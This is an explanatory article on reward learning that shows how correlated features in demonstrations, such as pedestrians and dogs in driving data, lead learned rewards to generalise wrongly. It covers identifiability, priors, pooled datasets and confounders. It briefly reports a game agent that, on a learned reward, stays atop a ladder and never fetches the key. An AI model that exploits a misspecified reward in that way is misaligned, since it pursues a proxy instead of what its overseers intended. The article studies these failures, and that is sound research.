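# Spurious state-feature correlations in demonstration data and why learned rewards generalise wrongly

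## What does it mean for a learned reward to attach to the wrong feature?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers, from examples of a person doing a task, what that person was trying to achieve. The system learns a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, and then chooses its own actions to score well. Engineers use this method for robots and self-driving cars because a good scoring rule for such tasks is hard to write by hand. In a characteristic failure, two properties of a situation always appear together in the examples, and the system learns to reward the one the person wasn't pursuing. The mistake has no visible effect until one property appears without the other.

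*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian with two dogs. The training data come from drivers who always stop when a person crosses the street with dogs. Dogs usually go out with people, so the rare case of a dog alone in the road may be missing from the data. The paper gives four reward functions that fit such data. The first rewards stopping for pedestrians, regardless of dogs; the second rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs; the third rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs; and the fourth rewards stopping for any object, even leaves or a plastic bag. The paper stipulates that the third is the intended reward, the one that expresses what the drivers want. All four give the same penalty for failing to stop for the person with the dogs.

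Suppose also that stopping costs a little time, so that the car drives on unless its reward function gives it a reason to stop. The four functions then lead to this behaviour:

| Reward function | Person alone | Person with dog | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians only | Stop | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrian and dog together | Drive on | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
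| Pedestrian or dog (intended) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| Any object | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

All four rewards in the table make the car stop for a person with a dog, the only case in the example's data. Mahmud and colleagues point out that, without further information, the system may settle on any of them more or less at random. Their remedy is to have a person check the system's explanations of its reward. They warn of a car with the pedestrian-and-dog reward that fails to stop for a dog without an owner. Taken literally, that reward also gives the car no reason to stop for a person without a dog, a worse consequence that they don't discuss. With the any-object reward, the car stops when it doesn't need to, for example for litter.

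The pedestrian-or-dog reward is the right one because of what these drivers care about, not because of anything in the recorded drives. If they had cared only about people, they could have produced exactly the same recordings, but the pedestrians-only reward would have been the intended one and a reward that also counted dogs would have been wrong. So whether a reward has attached to the wrong feature depends on the demonstrator's aims, and someone who has only the recordings may be unable to tell.

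### States, features, policies and rewards

A state is the situation at one moment, including where the car is and what is in the road. An action is something the car can do next, here braking or driving on. A state feature is a measurable property of the state, such as whether a dog is in the road. Mahmud and colleagues built a small simulated version of their example, DogWalk, in which each state consists of five features: location, human, dog, human and dog together, and harmless objects. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "brake whenever there is a person ahead".

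A reward function scores states, or states and actions, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set this out for highway driving. A driver trades off a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and so on. Let φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s) be numbers between 0 and 1 that measure such things in state s. The reward is then

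R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each weight w tells how much the corresponding feature counts, for or against. Abbeel and Ng remark that although they can both drive competently, they could not confidently write down the weights for driving well. That difficulty is the practical motive for learning them.

This form also gives "attach to the wrong feature" a fairly exact meaning. The learned reward gives nonzero weight to a feature the demonstrator doesn't care about, or zero weight to one the demonstrator does care about. DogWalk needs a separate feature for "human and dog together" because a sum of a human term and a dog term cannot be zero for each alone and nonzero for the pair. With this feature, the pedestrian-and-dog reward is another possible setting of the weights, and a learner can reach it as easily as the others.

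A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes this as a move from asking how to replicate an expert's behaviour to asking why the expert behaves that way.

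Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is an early example, and it is simple enough to follow step by step.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and work out how much of each feature it accumulates over a typical journey, with later moments counting for less than earlier ones.
2. Compare this with what the human driver accumulates, and find the weights under which the human does better than every policy found so far by the widest margin. These weights are the current guess at the reward.
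3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of weights gives the human a lead of more than some small amount ε over the best policy in the collection.

At that point, whatever the driver's true weights are (within a fixed bound on their size), at least one policy in the collection scores within ε of the driver under those weights. This is because a policy's total reward depends only on the weights and the feature totals it accumulates, so a policy that matches the driver's feature totals also matches the driver's score under any weights.

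The algorithm can therefore succeed without finding the right weights. Abbeel and Ng state that it "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This does not matter for their purpose, because they want a policy that performs well in the setting where the expert demonstrated, but the guarantee extends only to that setting. On streets where every dog has an owner, the car can match the human driver even if its weights are on the wrong feature, dog or owner, but it has no such guarantee on a street with stray dogs.

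### Why learn a reward instead of copying the driver?

If matching the driver is enough, one could skip the reward and copy the driver's actions, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the procedure: the engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model for the policy, defines a measure of the gap between the model's actions and the expert's, and adjusts the model to make the gap small. The method is simple and often works. Its main weakness is that small errors add up during a run and carry the robot into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where the demonstrations give little guidance.

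Abbeel and Ng observe that blindly following an expert's path down a highway would not work, because the traffic is different each time. They prefer to learn the reward because the field of reinforcement learning regards the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

A reward can transfer to conditions where a copied policy fails. Suppose the drivers recorded their demonstrations on dry roads and the car must now drive on ice. A copied policy brakes where the drivers braked, which is too late. A system that has a penalty for hitting people and a model of how the car slides can compute a new braking point that no driver demonstrated. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the common case of a robot whose demonstrations come from a simulator but which must work in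 the real world, possibly under extra constraints. Transferring the observed policy can fail there. IRL reduces the problem to finding the expert's reward and using it to plan in the new environment.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is bound to the dynamics of its training environment (how actions change the state there), whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer to dynamics the system has never encountered. The qualification is needed because demonstrations from one environment usually fit many reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli stress that these functions generalise differently, so functions that explain the old behaviour equally well can call for different behaviour in the new environment. The car in the example has this problem. If it has the pedestrian-and-dog reward,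 it will plan competently on ice, in fog and in a city it has never seen, but it will have no reason to brake for a lone dog in any of them.

Copying the demonstrated actions doesn't avoid this confusion. A cloned policy can also learn to brake only when a person and a dog are both in view, since that rule reproduces every recorded action. But people learn rewards expecting to use them in new settings, where a dog is most likely to appear without its owner.

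### One-way and two-way co-occurrence

Mahmud and colleagues use the term "spurious state feature correlations" for cases where several features always occur together in the data, which leads the system to learn a reward that does not match the intent. The correlation is present in the recordings but does not hold in general. Their definition covers two situations that differ considerably in what the system can still learn.

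In one-way co-occurrence, dogs always come with people, but people also appear alone. In two-way co-occurrence, neither appears without the other.

Seeing the difference requires a test for whether a reward function fits the data. Mahmud and colleagues use ranked pairs of journeys, and count a function as consistent if it gives the higher-ranked journey more total reward in every pair. For demonstrations without rankings, *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the work, uses a related test, in which a function is consistent with a policy if no other policy would collect more reward under it.

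In the one-way case, the data include people without dogs, and the drivers stop for them. The pedestrian-and-dog reward gives nothing for stopping at a lone pedestrian, so it cannot rank a journey with that stop above one without it, and the data rule it out. The pedestrians-only, pedestrian-or-dog and any-object rewards remain, though the any-object reward is ruled out too once the data include a driver who rightly ignores a plastic bag. The demonstrations show that people matter in their own right, but they show almost nothing about dogs. Even a function that counted a dog slightly against stopping would fit, provided that the weight on the person outweighed it. The same uncertainty arises in DogWalk, where Mahmud and colleagues note that it is unclear both which features deserve weight and whether that weight should be positive or negative.

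A preference for simple explanations does not help here and may make the problem worse. The presence of a person accounts for every stop in the one-way data, so a learner that favours rewards with few features will pick the pedestrians-only reward. The intended reward also covers dogs, which requires an extra feature that explains nothing the learner has seen.

With two-way co-occurrence, where people and dogs always appear together, more rewards fit the data. All four candidates fit, and so does a fifth that is not on the researchers' list, a reward for stopping only for dogs. A car with that reward would match the drivers on every recorded journey but would not stop for a person without a dog. A preference for simpler rewards does not favour people over dogs, because either feature alone accounts for all the stops.

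The published example doesn't fit neatly into either the one-way or the two-way case. Mahmud and colleagues mention only that dogs without pedestrians are missing from the data, which is the one-way case, but the pedestrian-and-dog reward stays on their list only if pedestrians without dogs are missing too. Real driving data contain plenty of people without dogs, so the one-way case is more realistic for a car. Two-way co-occurrence is easier to find in scenes laid out by a designer. Another of their test domains, WaterWorld, is a grid in which the agent loses reward for stepping into water. In the training version, the water is always on the same squares, so "this is water" and "this is one of those squares" are true in exactly the same states, and the penalty could belong to either. The test versions scatter the water over other squares.

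Features can also co-occur only some of the time. In one route-planning domain, roads with good mobile coverage tend to have a bad accident history, but a few roads may break the pattern. The data then contain some evidence about which feature matters, though perhaps not much.

The two cases also require different corrections. If people already appear alone in the recordings, adding one of a driver who stops for a lone dog would show that dogs count too. If people and dogs always appear together, the learner would also need to see a person alone, because the recording of the dog wouldn't show whether people count in their own right.

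## Why can demonstrations fail to tell two features apart?

A demonstration shows that a person chose one journey over others. If the person was pursuing a reward, the choice depended only on the journeys' total rewards. The total reward of a journey ξ is w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the journey's total for each feature and w lists the features' weights. When two features have the same totals on every journey, weight can move from one feature to the other without changing any journey's reward, so choices between those journeys can't reveal which feature the person cared about.

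### From choices to constraints on the weights

People make mistakes, so most methods assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who picks an option less often the worse it is. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, write the model like this. A person with weights w picks option c from a set of options C with probability

P(c | w, C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

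where r(c) is the total reward of option c under w, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures the person's reliability. At β = 0 the choices are random, and they approach perfect rationality as β grows, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*.

For a perfectly reliable person the model reduces to an inequality. The chosen journey ξ⁺ must score at least as well as any rejected journey ξ⁻:

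w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive inequalities of the same form from corrections, emergency stops and direct comparisons between journeys. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the consistent reward set. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) use such inequalities to describe exactly which weights make a given policy optimal, a result they credit to Ng and Russell (2000). The consistent reward set is never empty, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all journeys tie. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) mention this all-zero reward as a degenerate case among the many rewards that can explain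 the same observations.

Now suppose that Φ₁(ξ) = Φ₂(ξ) on every journey the person could have made. Together the two features contribute

w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) = (w₁ + w₂)Φ₁(ξ).

Adding any amount to w₁ and subtracting the same amount from w₂ doesn't change the total reward of any journey. Whatever β is, it also doesn't change any choice probability or the probability of any collection of recordings, however large. The data can therefore determine at most the sum w₁ + w₂.

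Larian and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If no combination of the differences in feature totals between an environment's possible journeys points in some direction of weight space, the weights can move in that direction without contradicting any feedback, even unlimited feedback of every kind. On streets where people and dogs always appear together, the missing direction is more weight on people and equally less on dogs. Journeys from another environment help only if their differences supply that direction.

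### A worked example

Take a car that can either stop or drive on. Stopping costs 1. Driving on past a person costs w_h, driving on past a dog costs w_d, and the two costs add up when both are in the road. Let h be 1 if a person is there and 0 otherwise, and let d do the same for a dog. The noisy model then gives

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w_h·h + w_d·d − 1))).

The true weights are w_h = 4 and w_d = 4, so these drivers care equally about people and dogs. The table compares these weights with two wrong settings, for drivers with β = 1.

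| Weights (w_h, w_d) | P(stop), person with dog | P(stop), person alone | P(stop), dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.27 |
| (4, 4) | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (0, 8) | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.999 |

With two-way co-occurrence, every recording shows the person and the dog together, and the three settings predict the same behaviour in that case. Their predictions for a lone dog differ widely. Under (8, 0), the driver would stop for a lone dog at a rate of 0.27, the same rate as on an empty road, so the dog makes no difference.

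If the drivers were perfectly reliable, a stop for a pair would show only that w_h + w_d ≥ 1. Erratic drivers reveal a bit more, because how often they lapse depends on how much reward they lose by lapsing. With unlimited recordings, the learner could work out that the weights add up to 8. The consistent reward set would shrink from half the plane to a line, but all three settings in the table lie on that line.

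A learner can easily mistake remaining ambiguity for success. Brown and Niekum describe an earlier method that measured uncertainty by the volume of the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. If a demonstrator shows two equally good actions in the same state, the resulting constraints reduce that volume to zero and the method stops, even though the set may still contain a whole subspace of different rewards.

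In the one-way case people also appear alone, so assume the learner already knows that w_h = 4 and only has to infer whether w_d is 4 or 0. A stop for a pair has probability 0.9991 if the driver cares about dogs and 0.9526 if not, so one stop is weak evidence for caring. After a hundred such stops, the likelihood ratio is about 118 to 1 in favour of caring.

The learner draws this conclusion from the absence of mistakes. A driver with w_d = 0 would drive past a pair about five times in a hundred, and the recordings contain no such lapse. But a more reliable driver makes hardly any mistakes whether w_d is 0 or 4. At β = 3, the same hundred stops favour w_d = 4 by only 1.01 to 1, and it would take more than 38,000 stops to reach 118 to 1. For a perfectly reliable driver, any w_d of −3 or more fits.

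When a dog appears alone, a stop by a more reliable driver gives stronger evidence about w_d. One such stop favours w_d = 4 over w_d = 0 by 3.5 to 1 at β = 1 and by 21 to 1 at β = 3. When a person is also present, greater reliability makes the stop less informative about w_d, because the person is already reason enough to stop.

Chan and colleagues found that imperfect demonstrators can reveal more about their rewards than perfect ones. They simulated people with various kinds of irrationality in 20 small random decision problems and inferred the rewards from their behaviour. All but one kind of irrationality had some setting that allowed better inference than perfect rationality did. In one of their examples, a driver who looks only a short way ahead starts to overtake if they like speed, whereas a far-sighted driver stays in lane whether or not they like speed.

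The benefit depends on having the right model of the mistakes. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than a guess from the prior. In the car example, suppose the driver doesn't care about dogs and has β = 3, but the learner assumes β = 1. The driver will stop for a hundred pairs in a row with probability 0.99, because of the people. The learner will then favour the wrong conclusion, that the driver cares about dogs, by 118 to 1, and more data will strengthen the error. Checking the empty roads would reveal the wrong β here, since the driver stops there 5% of the time, not the 27% expected if β were 1. Real mistakes are harder to model, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how people's behaviour relates to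 their preferences will be completely free of such errors.

### Options the driver rejected

So far the driver could only stop or drive on. Real drivers also choose routes, so a situation that never appears in the recordings can still affect the inference if the driver could have entered it.

Suppose a dog is asleep on the direct street, with nobody around, and the driver sees it from the junction. The driver can take a detour with a penalty of 0.5, go down the street and stop for the dog with a penalty of 1, or drive past it with a penalty of w_d. If w_d is 0, the driver gains nothing from the detour. At β = 1 the driver would take it with probability 0.31 if w_d = 0 and 0.61 if w_d = 4, so each detour favours w_d = 4 by about 2 to 1. Seven detours give slightly stronger evidence than the hundred stops for pairs, even though none of the seven recordings contains an encounter with a lone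 dog.

A detour is evidence that the driver wants to avoid something only if it is longer than the alternative, because the driver would have taken a shorter route anyway. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a six-cell grid of white and grey squares in which the agent has to reach one corner. A demonstration from one starting cell avoids the grey square but is also consistent with grey and white being equally bad. A demonstration that avoids grey from the top right cell makes sense only if grey is sufficiently worse than white. That single demonstration gives as much information as the whole policy would.

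The learner also needs accurate information about which options the person was choosing between. If roadworks had closed the direct street, the seven detours would show nothing about dogs, but a learner with no data on the closure would still count them as evidence. Freedman and colleagues call this choice set misspecification. In their everyday example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considered only routes that end at a goal square, and therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward. In their worst cases, the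 robot inferred roughly the opposite of the truth.

### What breaks the tie

When several reward functions fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the learner returns. In Bayesian methods this is the prior, the probability assigned to each setting of the weights before any data arrive. The probability of a setting afterwards is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data under that setting. The data are equally probable under every setting on the line w_h + w_d = 8, so even after a million drives the odds between (8, 0) and (4, 4) are the same as in the prior.

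Other methods penalise large weights. A squared penalty, w_h² + w_d², is 32 for (4, 4) and 64 for (8, 0) or (0, 8), so the learner splits the credit equally. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has a similar effect because it limits the sum of the squared weights. The equal split is correct here, but the learner would also split the credit equally for drivers with weights (8, 0). *Random lasso* (2011) points out that in regression, squared penalties pull the weights of highly correlated variables together even when their true effects differ in size or have opposite signs. It gives the example of egg consumption, where two highly correlated variables have opposite effects on health.

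A sparse penalty adds up the absolute values |w_h| + |w_d|. The lasso, a statistical method, uses this penalty to get a model with few nonzero weights. In the example, the penalty is 8 for every split between two non-negative weights, so the tie remains, and noise or some detail of the software determines which split is chosen. In ordinary regression, the lasso usually keeps one member of a highly correlated group, according to *Regression shrinkage and grouping of highly correlated predictors with HORSES* (2013). *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that with two equally good measurements of the same hidden quantity, the lasso tends to pick either with equal probability.

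Even the choice of units affects how the cost is divided between the dog and the person. If the engineer records a dog as 2 instead of 1, the drives don't change, but a smaller weight on dogs now has the same effect. Under the squared penalty, the dog then accounts for 6.4 of the 8 units of cost and the person for 1.6. Under the sparse penalty, the dog accounts for all 8.

Even without an explicit penalty, neural networks rely on some features more than others. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how often it agrees with the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract and use it. Among equally predictive features, a network will probably rely most on the most available one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that when two features each predicted the answer 90% of the time, networks relied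 more on the more available one. If that feature was available enough, they relied on it more even when it was less predictive. In one test, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on an object that covered more pixels. These networks were classifying inputs, not learning rewards, but if the same bias carries over, a network that sees the road through a camera might credit the person over the dog simply because people look bigger.

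A prior can include real knowledge, for example if the engineer has asked drivers about dogs. That knowledge comes from their answers, and the demonstrations add nothing to it. Penalties, units and pixel counts are not evidence of what the drivers want.

### When the correlation is strong but not perfect

If a lone dog turns up now and then, the tie is no longer exact and more data will eventually help, though it may take a long time. Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a lone dog and the rest involve pairs. At β = 1, four stops for lone dogs favour (4, 4) over (8, 0) by about 157 to 1, but the learner needs around 4,000 encounters to see four lone dogs, or 400,000 if lone dogs make up one encounter in 100,000. Encounters with pairs don't help distinguish the two settings, since both predict them equally well.

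*Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) warns that when variables are strongly correlated, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated weights. Predictions may also become unstable, particularly if the variables are related differently in new data.

A learner that prefers simple explanations needs more data to reject a misleading feature when that feature gives a simpler rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models a neural network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of its data. The total length for N examples is L + N·D, where L is the length of the rule and D is the average length per example needed to correct the rule's errors. Suppose a rule based on the misleading feature is shorter by ΔL but needs ΔD more correction per example. The learner then switches to the better rule when N exceeds ΔL/ΔD.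 If the correlation is perfect, ΔD is zero and no amount of data will make the learner switch.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they moved to shape. Across all the set-ups, including others in which the misleading feature was the complex one, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The change was gradual, so a network near the switching point may use both features.

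### Which ambiguity is harmless?

Some of the ambiguity in the data is harmless. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of journeys unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every reward if all the journeys are equally long. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates this superficial ambiguity from cases where the observed behaviour is optimal under two substantively different rewards. Researchers often remove the superficial kind by convention. For instance, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. Rescaling does matter if the learned reward must be weighed against something with a fixed size, such as the stopping cost of 1 in the car example. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies such a case, where each task adds its own known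 reward to the person's hidden one. In that setting, two hidden rewards lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant.

A less obvious harmless change is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), here standing for a potential and not for feature totals, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Along a journey each state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for all journeys from there. The best policy is therefore the same in every environment.

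Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what remains open when the data are unlimited. They consider rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. For a noisily rational demonstrator in a known environment, the recordings fix the reward except for these changes:

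- potential shaping;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same;
- any change at all to the reward for transitions that cannot occur from the starting states.

Demonstrations from a perfectly rational demonstrator leave the reward more ambiguous, because the demonstrator never visits many of the states they could reach. Skalse and colleagues write that the reward in those states can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily". It can't be so high that the demonstrator should have gone there.

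Lone dogs fall under the last item on the list if they cannot occur in the training environment. If they can occur, even rarely, unlimited data from a noisy driver would eventually determine their weight in the reward. This assumes infinite data and a correct model of the driver, and a real project has neither.

Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in a learned reward harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources they study are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. But moving weight from dogs to people neither rescales nor shapes the reward, and it changes which action is best when a dog appears alone.

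The other two items on the list can also cause trouble if the dynamics change. Suppose that braking always brings the car to a halt on dry roads. A reward for pressing the brake and a reward for coming to a halt then fit the same recordings, but they differ on ice, where the car may slide. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences differ between the training environment and the new one, then for any average value, some reward that fits all the training data gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof relies on letting the reward depend on the next state.

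Simpler rewards, which depend only on the state and the action, are still partly ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this by counting in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions, there are n·k unknown rewards. A fully known policy provides only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n unknowns remain. With 10 states and 2 actions, that leaves 10 unknowns out of 20. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit and adds that it holds however rich the data are. The remaining unknowns act as a shaping potential, but the learned reward includes their effect as an average over the next states that were likely in training. If the same action starts to lead elsewhere, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and an ambiguity that was harmless in the old environment can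 change the car's behaviour in the new one.

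## Where do the misleading correlations come from?

A learner can confuse two features only if something makes them appear together in the recordings. Whether more recordings will separate them depends on the cause. Causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B, help distinguish the possible causes. Two features can be correlated with no arrow between them.

### Features that share a cause

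*Dog walk → person in the road; dog walk → dog in the road*

Walking a dog brings both the person and the dog into the road, so the walk is a common cause of their presence there. If lone dogs make up one encounter in a thousand, a sample of 500 will contain none with probability 0.61, and the correlation in the sample is then perfect. Mahmud and colleagues add that people often can't fill such gaps on purpose, because some journeys are impractical or risky to demonstrate. Recording how drivers react to a lone dog, for example, would mean letting one loose in traffic.

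The same thing happens with text. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) study reward models, which learn from people's choices between two answers by a language model. Complete answers tend to be long, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, truthfulness and instruction following have a correlation of 0.63. They trained reward models on samples with different correlations between these two qualities, then tested them on answers where the correlation was negative. Raising the training correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy on those answers from 64.5% to 57.8%, but lowered accuracy on new answers that resembled the training data only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

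The common cause can also be a trait of the person choosing. In another of their examples, medical experts ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other people do. A learner without data on who is choosing may predict that anyone who asks a niche question wants jargon.

### Pooled demonstrations

Combining recordings from several places can create a correlation that was absent in each place. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect in large robot datasets, which combine many smaller collections. Suppose one laboratory films from the left and records only tasks with spoons, while another films from the right and records only tasks with cans. The laboratory is then a common cause of the viewpoint and the task, so in the combined data the viewpoint predicts whether the task involves spoons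 or cans.

Xing and colleagues measure the link between viewpoint and task with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. They take two equally large collections that share no viewpoints or tasks, and assume that viewpoint and task are independent within each. The measure is then 4/(D + 4), where D is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of both factors in both collections. With one viewpoint and one task per collection, D is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks per collection, D is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. Their robots copied actions and did not learn rewards, but a reward learner with the same data would face the same correlation.

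Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, describe a less obvious effect of pooling, which arises when a learner labels everything the demonstrators did as "expert". Their causal graph covers one transition, or one step of a journey. It contains the state, the action, the next state, a label for whether the step is of expert quality, an index for the source of the recording (such as a driver or a site), and an unobserved variable that may differ between sources. The learner should not learn any link between the source and the label that is unrelated to what makes a step good.

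Such a link can run through a feature that has no bearing on quality, such as which of several equally good streets the driver takes:

*Driver's private preference → street taken ← label "expert"*

The second arrow represents selection, not a physical effect of the label on where a car goes. The expert recordings contain only the streets that these particular drivers like, so the label affects which streets appear in the data. The street is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The two causes of a collider can be unrelated overall but related among cases where the collider has the same value.

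Suppose ten equally good streets lead to a station. Driver A always takes Church Street and driver B always takes River Road. The learner has 50 drives from each driver and compares each set with 50 trial drives of its own, spread evenly over the ten streets.

| Drives along Church Street | Expert | Trial | Share that are expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A's batch | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Driver B's batch | 0 | 5 | 0% |
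| Both batches pooled | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Half the drives in each batch are expert drives, so the batch alone gives no information about the label. But it gives a lot of information among drives along Church Street, because the share of expert drives there differs sharply between the batches. A learner that pools the batches sees only each street's overall share, which is 83% for both Church Street and River Road and zero for the other eight streets. It therefore rewards the two streets that the drivers happen to use out of habit, although all ten are equally good. Ovinnikov and colleagues use this kind of instability between batches in a training penalty.

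Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, built a similar case in simulation. The true reward depended only on the distance to a target, but each expert passed through a different intermediate point on the way there.

Leaving actions out of the recordings opens another path, *site → next state ← action → label*. On ice, the same braking leads to a longer slide. If the recordings show the slide but not the pedal, either ice or poor braking could explain it, so the site becomes informative about how well the person drove. Recording the pedal blocks this path.

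### Means mistaken for ends

*Climb the ladder → get the key → finish the level*

Getting the key is a mediator, a step through which an action produces its result. People pursue such steps for what they lead to, but a learner may reward them for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she only wants to be healthy.

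Their formal result uses the value V*(s) of a state, which measures how much reward above the long-run average a person can collect from there by acting as well as possible. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive c and some constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − κ)r + κV*,

where r is the intended reward and κ, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation.

Marklund and colleagues then construct an environment with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 and where the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a reward of M and sends the agent back to the common state.

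With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a round trip takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Yet if the common state has value 0, the instrumental state has value 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards collects 16.8 per step by staying in the instrumental state and 2.1 per step by making round trips, so it stays there forever. With these numbers, any κ above about 0.13 causes this.

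Their first theorem generalises the example. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, optimising the learned reward earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The second theorem shows how a common method produces the conflation. A person compares pairs of one-step journeys from the same state, judging each by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. The learner assumes the person judged by reward alone. If the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. The third theorem shows that an agent optimising this reward in the three-state environment earns −1 per step whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.08 at ε = 1/15. When the journeys are longer, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

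The first and third theorems apply only to this small environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems where high-reward states are hard to revisit and low-reward stepping stones are easy to revisit. They cite an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge that was trained on a learned reward. It climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key. IRL from full demonstrations has some protection if it models the person's planning correctly. It can rule out a reward under which the person should have stayed on the ladder, because no demonstrator did.

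### Causes missing from the recordings

*Front car slows → driver brakes; front car slows → gap shrinks*

A driver sees the tail light of the car in front, but a drone filming from above may not record it. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use this case to show that an imitator that perfectly reproduces the recorded behaviour can still perform worse than the driver. A reward learner may attribute the driver's behaviour to the shrinking gap between the cars when the tail light explains it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related example in which IRL fails because the data omit the front car's deceleration, which affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars.

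IRL can also wrongly credit the action itself. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. Under the noisy model with β = 1, a 75% share for B implies that its reward is about 1.1 higher than A's for every patient. But every doctor chose correctly, because A is better for the patients with low blood pressure.

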